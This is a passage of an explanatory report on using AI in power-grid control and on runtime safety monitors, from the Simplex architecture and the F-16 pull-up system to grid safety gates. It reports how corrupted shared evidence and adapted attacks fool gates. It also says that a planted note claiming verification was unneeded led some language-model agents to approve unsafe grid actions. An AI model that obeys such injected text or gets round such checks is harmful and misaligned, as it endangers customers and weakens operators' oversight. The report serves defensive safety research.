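Researchers would also like AI to reroute power. A substation often has two busbars, the heavy conductors that join its lines together, and operators can move a line from one to the other. This changes how power flows through the surrounding grid and can relieve an overload without starting another plant. Choosing an arrangement is hard because there are so many. A substation with *n* connections has 2^(*n*−1) possible arrangements, or 32 for six connections and 2,048 for twelve, and operators can combine changes at several substations.

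In 2019, the French grid operator RTE began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants write a program, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. One competition in 2020 used a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, and an opponent that attacked lines without warning. The simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, which can overload other lines. The program loses if the grid collapses.

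Successful programs, including the winning entries, have kept simulated grids running through many such attacks. They typically do nothing until a line is close to its limit. Then the neural network proposes a few promising changes, and a conventional calculation tests each one before the program acts.

The simulator computes the steady flow of power at each five-minute step and leaves out what happens between steps. A switching action that looks harmless at the next step could therefore cause a voltage problem that spreads in five seconds. Success in the competition is evidence that learned programs can find useful grid arrangements, but much weaker evidence that they could switch a real grid safely.

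*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which surveyed 110 experts, found that grid operators need to change their research and development environments to make faster progress with AI while keeping testing quality and safety high.

The US government is funding both tools and tests. Its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, is paying for tools that manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up studies of whether new plants can connect safely (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). The Energy Department's cybersecurity and emergency office, CESER, plans to expand an AI testbed under AI-FORTS, a programme covering *operational technology*, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical plant such as generators, valves and switches. A testbed would let engineers see what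 an AI agent does with control equipment before the agent is used on a grid that serves customers. CESER's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 gives the programme's aims as securing control systems and protecting infrastructure from attack, so it may produce more evidence about hostile interference than about ordinary mistakes.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed agents that use the old methods rather than replace them. As Khuhro describes it, an agent checks for overloads, looks for a remedy and then uses a conventional solver to run the N-1 calculation again on its own recommendation. The laboratory also found that language models invent data categories and sometimes ignore instructions. It warned that stale data could lead an agent to invalid answers and even contribute to cascading failures. The solver would catch an overload the agent had caused, but it could miss one if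 the agent gave it an outdated list of lines in service.

### What NERC and the security agencies advise

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC said the human operator should have the final say on actions that AI generates. This suits tools such as the California outage review, where a person has hours to look at the evidence, but is poorly suited to frequency control, where automatic disconnections would begin before an operator had read a recommendation. Utilities also can't be fined for ignoring the white paper, because it isn't a reliability standard.

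In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published more detailed advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

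The agencies don't define exactly where a safety decision begins. A language model that opened a breaker would clearly be making one. A model that ranks alarms leaves the decision to the operator, but it affects which problem the operator looks at first, and with two hundred alarms on the screen, that may determine what the operator does. The agencies observe that companies typically use language models in business systems and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. The new alarm assistants don't fit this pattern well because they bring language models into the control room.

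The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also ask for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the switch. To keep attackers out, they prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back to the plant. A tool that predicts generator failures can work this way because it only needs to read measurements and send a recommendation to the maintenance staff.

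They also advise operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real events, because rare failures create the same base-rate problem as rare military targets. If two of a utility's 10,000 transformers were about to fail and its model wrongly flagged 0.5% of the healthy ones, staff would receive about 50 false warnings and might soon stop reading them.

The advice is sensible but voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They don't specify an acceptable failure rate or a test to show that a system meets it.

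From December 2027, the EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems will also apply to AI used as a safety component in managing electricity supply.

### A model can change without a change request

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the closest thing American grids have to mandatory rules for control software. They concern security, so they don't address whether a model's advice is right. But one of them, CIP-010, requires utilities to control changes to important systems, which ought to help with AI.

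Under the version that utilities have followed for years, a utility records a *baseline* for each covered system, listing its operating system, installed software and versions, open network ports and security patches. When something on the list changes, staff authorise the change, check its effect on security and update the record.

Suppose a utility rents an alarm assistant that runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor replaces the model overnight without the utility's knowledge or approval. The utility's own software, ports and patches stay the same, so its configuration still matches the baseline. The next day, the assistant ranks an overheating transformer twelfth in the alarm list, where the old model would have ranked it second.

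The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes several ways this could happen. A vendor can switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee can connect an approved tool to a new source of data. The gap follows from what the baseline records, although Ampyx sells advice on this subject and so has an interest in finding gaps. Its remedy starts with a modest step, a list of which AI tools a utility has, what they connect to and who uses them.

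A new version of the rule doesn't clearly solve the problem. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards, which take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC's *CIP-010-5* gives examples of changes that may alter how cyber security controls behave, such as installing a software update or a patch. A new model might rank alarms differently without affecting any password, firewall or log. Utilities could still choose to treat it as a change, but the standard is meant to protect the system from intruders rather than from a worse model.

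One practical check is to run the assistant every night on a fixed set of past alarm episodes. If an update made it miss 1% of critical alarms, a set of 500 independent cases would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of revealing at least one miss. If it missed 0.1%, the chance would be only 39%. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two nights. The utility would have to repeat the cases to distinguish the effect of an update from ordinary variation.

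Such a test also works better if the vendor cooperates. CISA and its partners advise utilities to write contracts that require vendors to explain the AI features in their products, report signs that a model can give improper advice, and let the operator disable features. A large utility may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small rural one buying a standard product probably can't.

Continuous retraining would make the problem worse, and the California project's developers advise against it. Khuhro writes that a control room needs reproducible, validated results, so a model should not update itself blindly in real time.

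### Models on somebody else's computers

The CIP standards apply most strictly to systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. This test is reasonable for a controller that opens breakers, but harder to apply to an AI system that only advises operators. An assistant that reviews tomorrow's outages probably doesn't meet the test. One that recommends which customers to cut off during an emergency might, depending on whether the utility thinks operators would act on a wrong answer.

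If a covered system runs on a vendor's or cloud company's machines, the utility also has to show an auditor how it controls equipment that it doesn't own and may not be able to locate. Some utilities avoid this by running models with downloadable weights on their own computers, which also means the model can't change unless they change it.

NERC is working on rules for hosted systems. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) recommends raising its project on outside cloud services from medium to high priority. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that in April NERC was exploring a separate "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party systems, with more flexible requirements than the existing ones. These rules could make it easier to use hosted AI legally, but they would do little about problems like the alarm assistant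 that got worse overnight unless they also cover changes in a model's behaviour.

State regulators have also started looking at AI. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### Many small devices under one controller

The CIP standards sort systems by the damage they could do. Major control centres are high impact, and large power stations, generally those with at least 1,500 megawatts at one site, are medium impact. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) notes that most systems are low impact and have fewer requirements. NERC's roadmap finds that most of the operational technology that runs the grid is now outside the medium- and high-impact rules.

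Home batteries, car chargers and rooftop solar panels mostly fall below even the low-impact category because they connect to local distribution networks. Technical standards specify how each device must respond to abnormal voltage or frequency, but a single company may control a very large number of these devices through one program.

Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Suppose a company controls 300,000 home batteries that can each charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts. If a faulty update switched them all from discharging to charging, each would change the balance by 10 kilowatts, and together they would use up the whole reserve. A single battery is too small to affect an N-1 calculation, and the program that controls all the batteries isn't on the list of elements that might fail.

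Small devices can make a grid safer when they fail independently, since losing one battery is much less serious than losing a reactor. But when they share a program, one fault can make them all fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Two simple precautions would be to limit how fast the whole fleet may change its output and to send updates to a few thousand homes first. Some companies may already do both, but a grid operator often has no right to check.

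In 2026, FERC approved a standard that strengthens the rules for low-impact systems because it was concerned that a coordinated cyberattack on many of them could do far more damage than an attack on one. A bad model update could have a similar effect without an attacker. But the standard covers only systems that belong to the main transmission grid, and NERC's roadmap proposes continued monitoring, not new requirements, for companies that aggregate small devices.

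The industry regards other problems as more urgent than these. When NERC surveyed companies about 34 security risks in 2025, attacks on the control systems of such aggregators ranked 17th and attacks on AI tools 18th, according to slides from Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability body for Texas. Supply chains and ransomware ranked highest. This may be a fair ranking of present dangers, since AI still controls little directly, but the survey covered hostile acts and so didn't measure how worried companies were about models making mistakes.

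### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power just after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, though not because of AI. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. It attributed the blackout to several interacting problems, including oscillations, poor voltage control and power plants disconnecting in quick succession.

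Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lines that carry little power supply reactive power, so their voltage tends to rise.

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the Spanish grid oscillated twice. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, among other measures, but these steps also raised the voltage.

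Operators were relying on conventional power stations to absorb reactive power and bring the voltage down, but several of the stations absorbed less than the rules required. Many solar and wind farms kept a fixed ratio between reactive and ordinary power, as Spanish rules then provided. They therefore didn't absorb more when the voltage rose, and when they cut their output for other reasons they absorbed less, which pushed the voltage up further.

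In the last minute before the cascade, about 200 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnected. Demand on the local networks also appeared to rise by roughly 300 megawatts. The investigators couldn't be sure why, but rooftop solar panels switching off would have looked like a rise in demand to the operators, who had no direct measurements from such small devices.

Then a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. Its protection had responded to high voltage on the plants' side, although the voltage on the transmission side was still within its permitted range. About 20 seconds later, more plants disconnected in Badajoz, Seville and other provinces. Each had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the rest. Within seconds the peninsula lost synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and the lines to France disconnected.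 Automatic systems cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling, but removing demand tends to raise voltage, which was already too high.

The first plants to disconnect had been supplying about 2,000 megawatts, less than the 3,000 megawatts that Europe's reserves can cover. The N-1 rule would have treated the loss of any one of these plants as survivable, and on its own it probably was. But the rule's calculation doesn't account for one loss causing the next plant to disconnect at a voltage it was supposed to withstand.

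An AI controller trained on simulations in which every plant followed the grid code would have had the same error as the operators' models. Even with perfect voltage data at 12:32, it might have chosen an action that depended on power stations absorbing reactive power they didn't absorb. The simulator in Learning to Run a Power Network uses five-minute steps, so it couldn't have represented the cascade.

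Machine learning might have helped earlier, though. If a power station regularly absorbs too little reactive power, its routine measurements show it, and software that compares each plant's record with its obligations could find the problem weeks before an emergency. Grid operators would need access to the data. The panel's recommendations include better monitoring of the system's behavior and more data exchange between the companies that run it.

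## Can a separate safety check contain a controller that nobody can verify?

An ordinary N-1 calculation can catch an AI program's dangerous recommendation, and engineers use the same idea in machines that act without waiting for a person. They let a controller that nobody can verify run the machine, but add a *runtime monitor*, a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, to block or replace the controller's unsafe actions. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and on whatever takes over from the controller.

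### The Simplex architecture

Many such designs follow the four-part *Simplex architecture*, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

1. The **advanced controller** does the normal work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has verified it.
2. The **safety controller** can do little except keep the machine out of danger, for example by braking in a straight line. It is simple enough to verify.
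3. The **monitor** tracks the machine's state and works out whether the advanced controller's next action could lead to harm.
4. The **switch** passes on the advanced controller's commands as long as the monitor accepts them. Otherwise it passes on the safety controller's.

The monitor must act before a limit is broken. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine in a *recoverable* state, one from which the safety controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this. Engineers work out the full set of recoverable states, then shrink it by the most that the state could change before the next check. Control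 switches to the safety controller as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

This arrangement avoids several of the problems with testing and proof. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor doesn't get harder as the advanced controller gets more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the check when they change that controller, so a company could retrain its network every week and keep the same proof for the monitor. But Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that engineers still need some confidence in the controller it watches.

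### A braking example

Suppose a driverless van is moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a wall, and its safety controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. By the formula *v*²/(2*a*), it needs 10 metres to stop. A monitor that switched to the safety controller exactly 10 metres from the wall would be too late, because the van keeps moving while the monitor and the brakes respond.

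Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage, and the neural network might be accelerating the van at 2 metres per second squared the whole time. In those 0.3 seconds the van covers 3.1 metres and reaches 10.6 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 11.2 metres, so the monitor should switch to the brakes if the wall is less than 14.3 metres away. At any greater distance, the van can still stop in time whatever the network does before the next check.

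The switching distance depends on the assumed braking rate. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the van would need 17.1 metres to stop, so switching at 14.3 metres would be too late. Engineers could design for ice, at 1 metre per second squared, but the monitor would then brake for anything within 59 metres, which would make the van useless in a city.

Walls also stay still, but other road users move. A monitor can calculate every position that they and the van could reach in the next few seconds, and switch if the two areas overlap. The areas rarely overlap on a race track or in open sky. But almost any pedestrian on a pavement could reach the road within two seconds, so a strict monitor would hardly let the van move. A more permissive monitor has to predict what pedestrians will probably do, so it needs the kind of model that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

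*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in how engineers calculate the switching rule. If they work it out in advance, the machine only has to check a simple formula, but the formula tends to be overcautious when the mathematics behind it covers only some of the recoverable states. Alternatively, the machine can simulate the safety controller's manoeuvre at every step. Hobbs and colleagues favour this for complex machines because simulating one manoeuvre is much easier than mapping every recoverable state, but the prediction gets less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

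Simulation also makes it possible to use a backup safety controller that nobody has verified. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace verification in advance. The backup proposes a complete escape plan, and the monitor accepts it only if a simulation shows that it is safe. If a later plan fails this check, the machine follows the last accepted one. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 fighter aircraft despite sometimes producing unsafe commands.

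The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes. If both controllers run on the same computer and it freezes, the backup controller cannot take over.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, where the human pilot is the advanced controller in Simplex terms. Auto GCAS takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, usually because the pilot has passed out or become disoriented.

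Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map, according to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014). It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

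In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Two more pilots passed out over Nevada in 2020. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*) that the pilots' own actions would have come too late.

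*Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives lower figures, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, probably because the page is older. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. A count of saves can't confirm that estimate because it leaves out any time the system should have acted and didn't.

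Testing provides better evidence. According to Air Combat Command, the test programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/*p* rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.2% per pull-up, provided the test flights resembled real emergencies. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

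The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system intervenes with less than 1.5 seconds left before a recovery would scrape the ground, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention doesn't count as a nuisance.

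Auto GCAS has an easier job than a monitor in a driverless taxi because mountains don't move, the map of them changes very little, and the sky above the aircraft is usually empty. But it still depends on correct information about the aircraft's position and orientation. If the navigation system is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the design requires it not to act when a system it relies on has failed.

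An accident in South Korea in May 2023 exposed this dependence. Eleven seconds after an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base into cloud, it lost part of its electrical power. Within 30 seconds the navigation system and Auto GCAS had both failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The instruments showed the pilot a false horizon with no sign that anything was wrong, as Pacific Air Forces' *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Osan Air Base F-16C mishap* confirms. The pilot ejected 710 feet above the ground and survived. This was a common-cause failure, in which one electrical fault deprived the pilot of both a reliable horizon and the system meant to rescue a disoriented pilot.

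### What the machine can fall back to

A monitor is only as useful as the safe state it can switch to, and some machines have a much better one than others.

| Machine | Usual fallback | When the fallback can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm | Stop and hold still | The arm is pinning someone's hand |
| Car or wheeled robot | Brake to a standstill | The vehicle is in a fast lane |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle in clear airspace | Fuel is low, or other aircraft are near |
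| Power grid | Reject the action and call an operator | A line is already overloaded |

In the fallbacks that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a car can park and stay parked, while an aircraft can circle at a safe height only for a while. A humanoid robot can do neither, because it falls over when its motors stop.

Stopping can also move the risk to someone else. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection robot that stops where it is when radiation passes the higher limit, ignores further commands from its operator and waits for retrieval. This prevents anyone from driving it further into danger, but it leaves the robot in high radiation, and a person may have to fetch it.

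More complicated fallbacks need more information, and the information can be wrong. After a collision in San Francisco, Cruise's taxi dragged a woman along the street while carrying out a fallback that told it to pull over. A machine with several monitors may also receive conflicting commands. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground near the edge of a no-fly zone, one monitor may command it to pull up and another to turn. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even though the aircraft may cross the boundary. A single monitor that handles all the dangers together can find a better way out, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it takes much more money and time to develop.

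For a power grid, the standard fallback is to do nothing. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a safety gate for language-model agents that propose actions such as disconnecting a line or cutting off customers. If the gate rejects a proposal, it sends no command to the equipment, lists the limits the action would have broken and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. This works well while the grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires it to keep operating within its limits after losing any one component. But if a line has just failed and a neighbouring line is overheating, doing nothing may let the second line fail too.

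### Shields for learned grid controllers

A *shield* is a monitor that checks individual actions instead of taking over the whole machine. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added one to programs trained by reinforcement learning to run a simulated power grid. Before each action, the shield simulates the next step. If the action would push any line above 98% of its limit, the shield rejects it and the program does nothing.

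Malik then tested how the programs performed when a line failed. Each run lasted 200 steps unless the grid collapsed first. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The third program is *hierarchical*: its neural network only chooses a broad goal from a short list, and conventional code handles the details.

| Program | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
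| No shield | 50 | 121% | – |
| Shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the time the ordinary program survived, but it didn't keep the lines within their limits. The highest loading still averaged 114%, probably because the failed line had already overloaded others, and rejecting bad actions doesn't repair an existing overload.

The shield may have contributed little to the best result. It rejected only one action in every four runs of the hierarchical program, so the program was mostly choosing safe actions already. Malik doesn't report how the program would have done in this test without a shield. On a much larger grid with no forced failures, even the program with neither a shield nor a hierarchy lasted all 200 steps, so that test shows little about what the shield adds.

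All this happened in a simulator, and the shield used the simulator's own model to predict each step, so its predictions were much better than any real operator could expect. Malik accepts that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for that model, and that looking one step ahead could miss overloads that build up slowly.

Zheng and colleagues, in their October 2026 research agenda, want the Simplex architecture to be the last layer of protection for any machine that uses large general-purpose models. They separate a model's capability from its authority. A model can propose any action, but it can control the machine only while the monitor can confirm the assumptions behind the safety argument. As uncertainty grows, the monitor would first allow fewer actions, then block specific actions, and finally hand control to the safety controller.

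The agenda sets out four unsolved problems: turning vague requirements such as "keep a safe distance" into conditions a monitor can check, ensuring that the monitor's explicit list of objects matches the physical world, combining evidence about separate components into a claim about the whole machine, and keeping that claim valid after updates. The second is the most serious for runtime monitors, because neither a monitor nor a proof can protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

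### When the check relies on the same evidence

Rafy's experiments show how much the gate depends on correct information. The gate keeps a digital model of the grid, works out what each proposed action would do, and releases the action only if every line, generator and customer limit would still hold. The language model has no direct access to the equipment. Rafy tested the gate on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points. In place of a real language model, the tests used a program that made random proposals and was set to make unsafe ones most of the time.

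In 500 trials, the generator made 421 unsafe proposals, and the gate blocked all of them. A check for correct command format blocked none, and a filter for suspicious text blocked only half. The gate also rejected no safe proposals, and it took less than a millisecond to decide.

But Rafy had used the same grid model to decide which proposals were unsafe and to run the gate. As Rafy says, the perfect score shows only that the gate followed its own rules correctly. So Rafy ran a second experiment in which the real grid differed from the gate's model.

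| Size of error | Unsafe actions accepted, customer demand wrong | Unsafe actions accepted, line ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

The gate accepted 30% of the unsafe actions when the real lines could carry 20% less than its records showed. If the records give a line's limit as 100 megawatts and the true limit is 80, the gate will approve an action that puts 90 on it. Errors in demand had less effect because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the errors in the line ratings all overstated capacity.

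A utility could set the gate to use a limit for every line that is lower than the line's rating. That would stop more unsafe actions, but it would also block some safe ones. It works only if the utility knows roughly how large the errors are.

### A gate with its own meters

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines cases where the agent and the gate agree only because both rely on the same false evidence. In what Xia calls a *shared-evidence failure*, the gate approves an action that breaks a safety limit because a measurement or record it depends on has been corrupted. The cause may be a fault or a deliberate attack, and the gate usually can't distinguish between them.

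Xia tested this on a simulated local grid, a standard feeder with 123 connection points and 26 solar power systems added. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, so operators sometimes limit how much these systems may export. Each test involved a request to let a group of these systems export more. The request was safe if the voltage stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal value everywhere on the feeder.

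The simulation hid the true grid from the gate, which had only measurements and records, as a real operator would. Xia ran 1,654 requests, some with correct evidence and the rest with evidence corrupted in various ways. All were close to the limit, where a small error matters most.

With correct evidence, a conventional gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. After Xia deliberately corrupted the evidence that the gate shared with the agent, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it included the usual statistical tests for bad data. The Midwest's operators in 2003 could at least tell from a mismatch between readings and model that something was wrong, but in Xia's test there was mostly no such warning.

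The alternative gate also uses a separate source of evidence, utilities' smart billing meters. It first applies the conventional check. Then it reads up to four meters where the action should raise the voltage most, adds the expected rise to each reading and compares the total with the limit. Finally, it carries out a quarter or half of the action and checks that the voltage changes as predicted. If any step fails, it rejects the request and refers it to a person.

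An invented example shows why the second step works. The voltage limit is 1.05, and the action should raise the voltage by 0.008. The shared estimate puts the present voltage at 1.036, so the conventional gate calculates 1.044 and approves the action. An independent meter at the same spot reads 1.046. Adding 0.008 gives 1.054, which is over the limit, so the new gate stops the action.

Xia also tried giving the meter readings to the program that estimates the state of the grid, but this worked much less well than the direct check. The estimator finds the best compromise among all its readings, so the many bad ones limit the effect of the few good ones. At the metered points, the good readings typically corrected only about 16% of the error. In the example, that would move the estimate from 1.036 to about 1.038, and the action would still pass at 1.046. When Xia set both methods to reject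 about the same share of safe requests, the estimator with the extra readings let through 32% of the unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check.

The next table compares the independent gate with the conventional one, including versions of the conventional gate that keep a safety margin below the limit.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, corrupted evidence | Safe requests rejected, correct evidence |
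|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional, 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional, 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| With independent meters | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin is a poor solution here. The 1% margin rejected every safe request and still approved more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. The independent meters were far more effective. Few unsafe requests got past them, and none of those exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

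Rejecting 22% of safe requests is still a drawback. Many of these rejections come from meter errors. If the true voltage is 1.043 and the action would raise it by 0.006, the result is a safe 1.049. But a meter that reads 0.3% too high gives 1.046, so the gate predicts 1.052 and rejects the request. The meter check rejected more than half of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those 0.75% to 1% below it. On an ordinary day most requests would probably be further away than that, so a utility could use the extra check only for requests close to the limit.

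Adding meters makes the gate safer but more restrictive. The gate approved 19% of unsafe requests with one meter and 0.2% with sixteen. But each extra meter is another chance for an error to block a safe request, and the share of safe requests rejected rose from 11% to 37%.

### Adapted attacks and wrong records

These results come from attacks designed to fool the conventional gate. Xia also let the simulated attacker adapt to each gate, knowing its rules and settings but not what the meters would read. At first, the independent gate approved 87% of the unsafe requests. Its meters were independent, but its prediction of how far the voltage would rise still used some of the corrupted evidence.

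Xia changed the prediction to start from the limits the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't falsify. On a fresh set of requests, adapted attacks then got 20% of the unsafe requests through the independent gate, compared with 78% through the estimator with the extra meter readings. For violations of more than 0.5%, the figures were 1.7% and 43%. The independent gate is better, but 20% is still far above the failure rates that safety standards allow. Xia tried only a limited set of attacks, so a more inventive attacker might get more unsafe requests through.

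Local grids carry power on three separate conductors, called phases, and utilities often have the wrong phase on file for a customer. With these ordinary mistakes in the records, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The meters helped less here because the utility uses the same faulty records to work out which phase each meter is on. The trial step caught some of the remaining errors, but a small trial changes the voltage only slightly, and that change is hard to distinguish from noise.

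### Language models that check for themselves

In most of the study, it made no difference who proposed the action. Xia also ran trials in which three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) handled the requests. They could use the grid model, read the independent meters, try out part of an action, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate a request. Nobody told them there was a gate.

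Contrary to Xia's expectation, the models did not fail like the conventional gate. They read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of cases, detected readings above the estimate, and reduced or refused the request. When corrupted measurements were the only interference, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests. A simple program that relied on the estimate approved all 174.

This caution was easily weakened. When Xia added a note claiming that no verification was needed, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Wrong phase records led to another five violations, four by Haiku and one by Sonnet. Written instructions to follow the gate's procedure didn't clearly help. Without the gate, the models caused eight violations across 330 unsafe requests, and the gate would have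 prevented seven of them.

In a second trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate itself as a tool. When using it was optional, Haiku did so in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because the gate had wrongly approved nearly all the unsafe actions that remained. For a program that never used the tool voluntarily, the requirement prevented 72 violations but also blocked every safe request, since the program never asked for approval.

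A compulsory gate therefore adds little when the agent is already careful, but its downside is also small. In the second trial, it reduced the share of safe solar power that the two models released by 2 to 5 percentage points. An operator can't know whether next month's model will be as careful, or what its data will contain. The trials used one family of models and tools that Xia designed, so other agents may behave quite differently.

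### What independence costs

Xia's results suggest a practical test for any runtime monitor. Engineers should list everything the monitor's conclusion depends on, including its prediction of what the action will do, and trace each item to its source. If the controller also uses an item, a fault in that item can make both wrong at the same time. The list has to include shared equipment such as the power supply, as the crash at Osan showed.

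Whether a check is independent depends on the fault it is meant to catch. Querying the solar systems again is useless if someone has tampered with their reports, because they will return the same false data. But if the reports are accurate and the utility's records are wrong, a second query is nearly as good as reading a separate meter. Extra meters bought to protect against attackers may therefore add much less protection against the utility's own clerical errors.

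Good independent evidence is also easier to get for some systems than for others. A voltage meter directly measures the quantity being limited, and the factory cart's laser scanner directly measures the distance to obstacles. No instrument directly measures whether a person at the kerb is about to step into the road, so a taxi's monitor needs a second interpretation of the scene, which may have the same weaknesses as the first.

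The time available further limits which sensors a safety check can use. Xia notes that reading smart meters on demand takes minutes. That is fast enough for a request to export more solar power this afternoon, but far too slow when a grid's frequency is falling or a van is 14 metres from a wall. Monitors for fast machines have to use sensors that are already on board and switched on. Making those sensors independent means paying for separate wiring, power and software on every machine, though most machines will never need them.

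## Can a human supervisor make up for missing assurance?

When an automatic safety check can't decide a case, the case usually goes to a person. Rafy's and Xia's grid gates both work this way, NERC wants operators to have the final say on AI-generated actions, and Uber put an operator behind the wheel of its test car. A safety argument that relies on a person depends on how often that person will notice a dangerous action and stop it.

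A supervisor needs *time* to act before the harm happens, a *view of the physical state* that doesn't come from the controller being supervised, the *skill* to work out what is wrong and correct it, and the *authority* to overrule the machine. A worker walking beside the factory cart can see a kneeling colleague whom the cart's camera has missed, and can press a red button. If the same worker sat in an office watching a map of the cart's detections, the aisle would look empty and the worker would have no reason to press the button.

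### How much safety a supervisor can add

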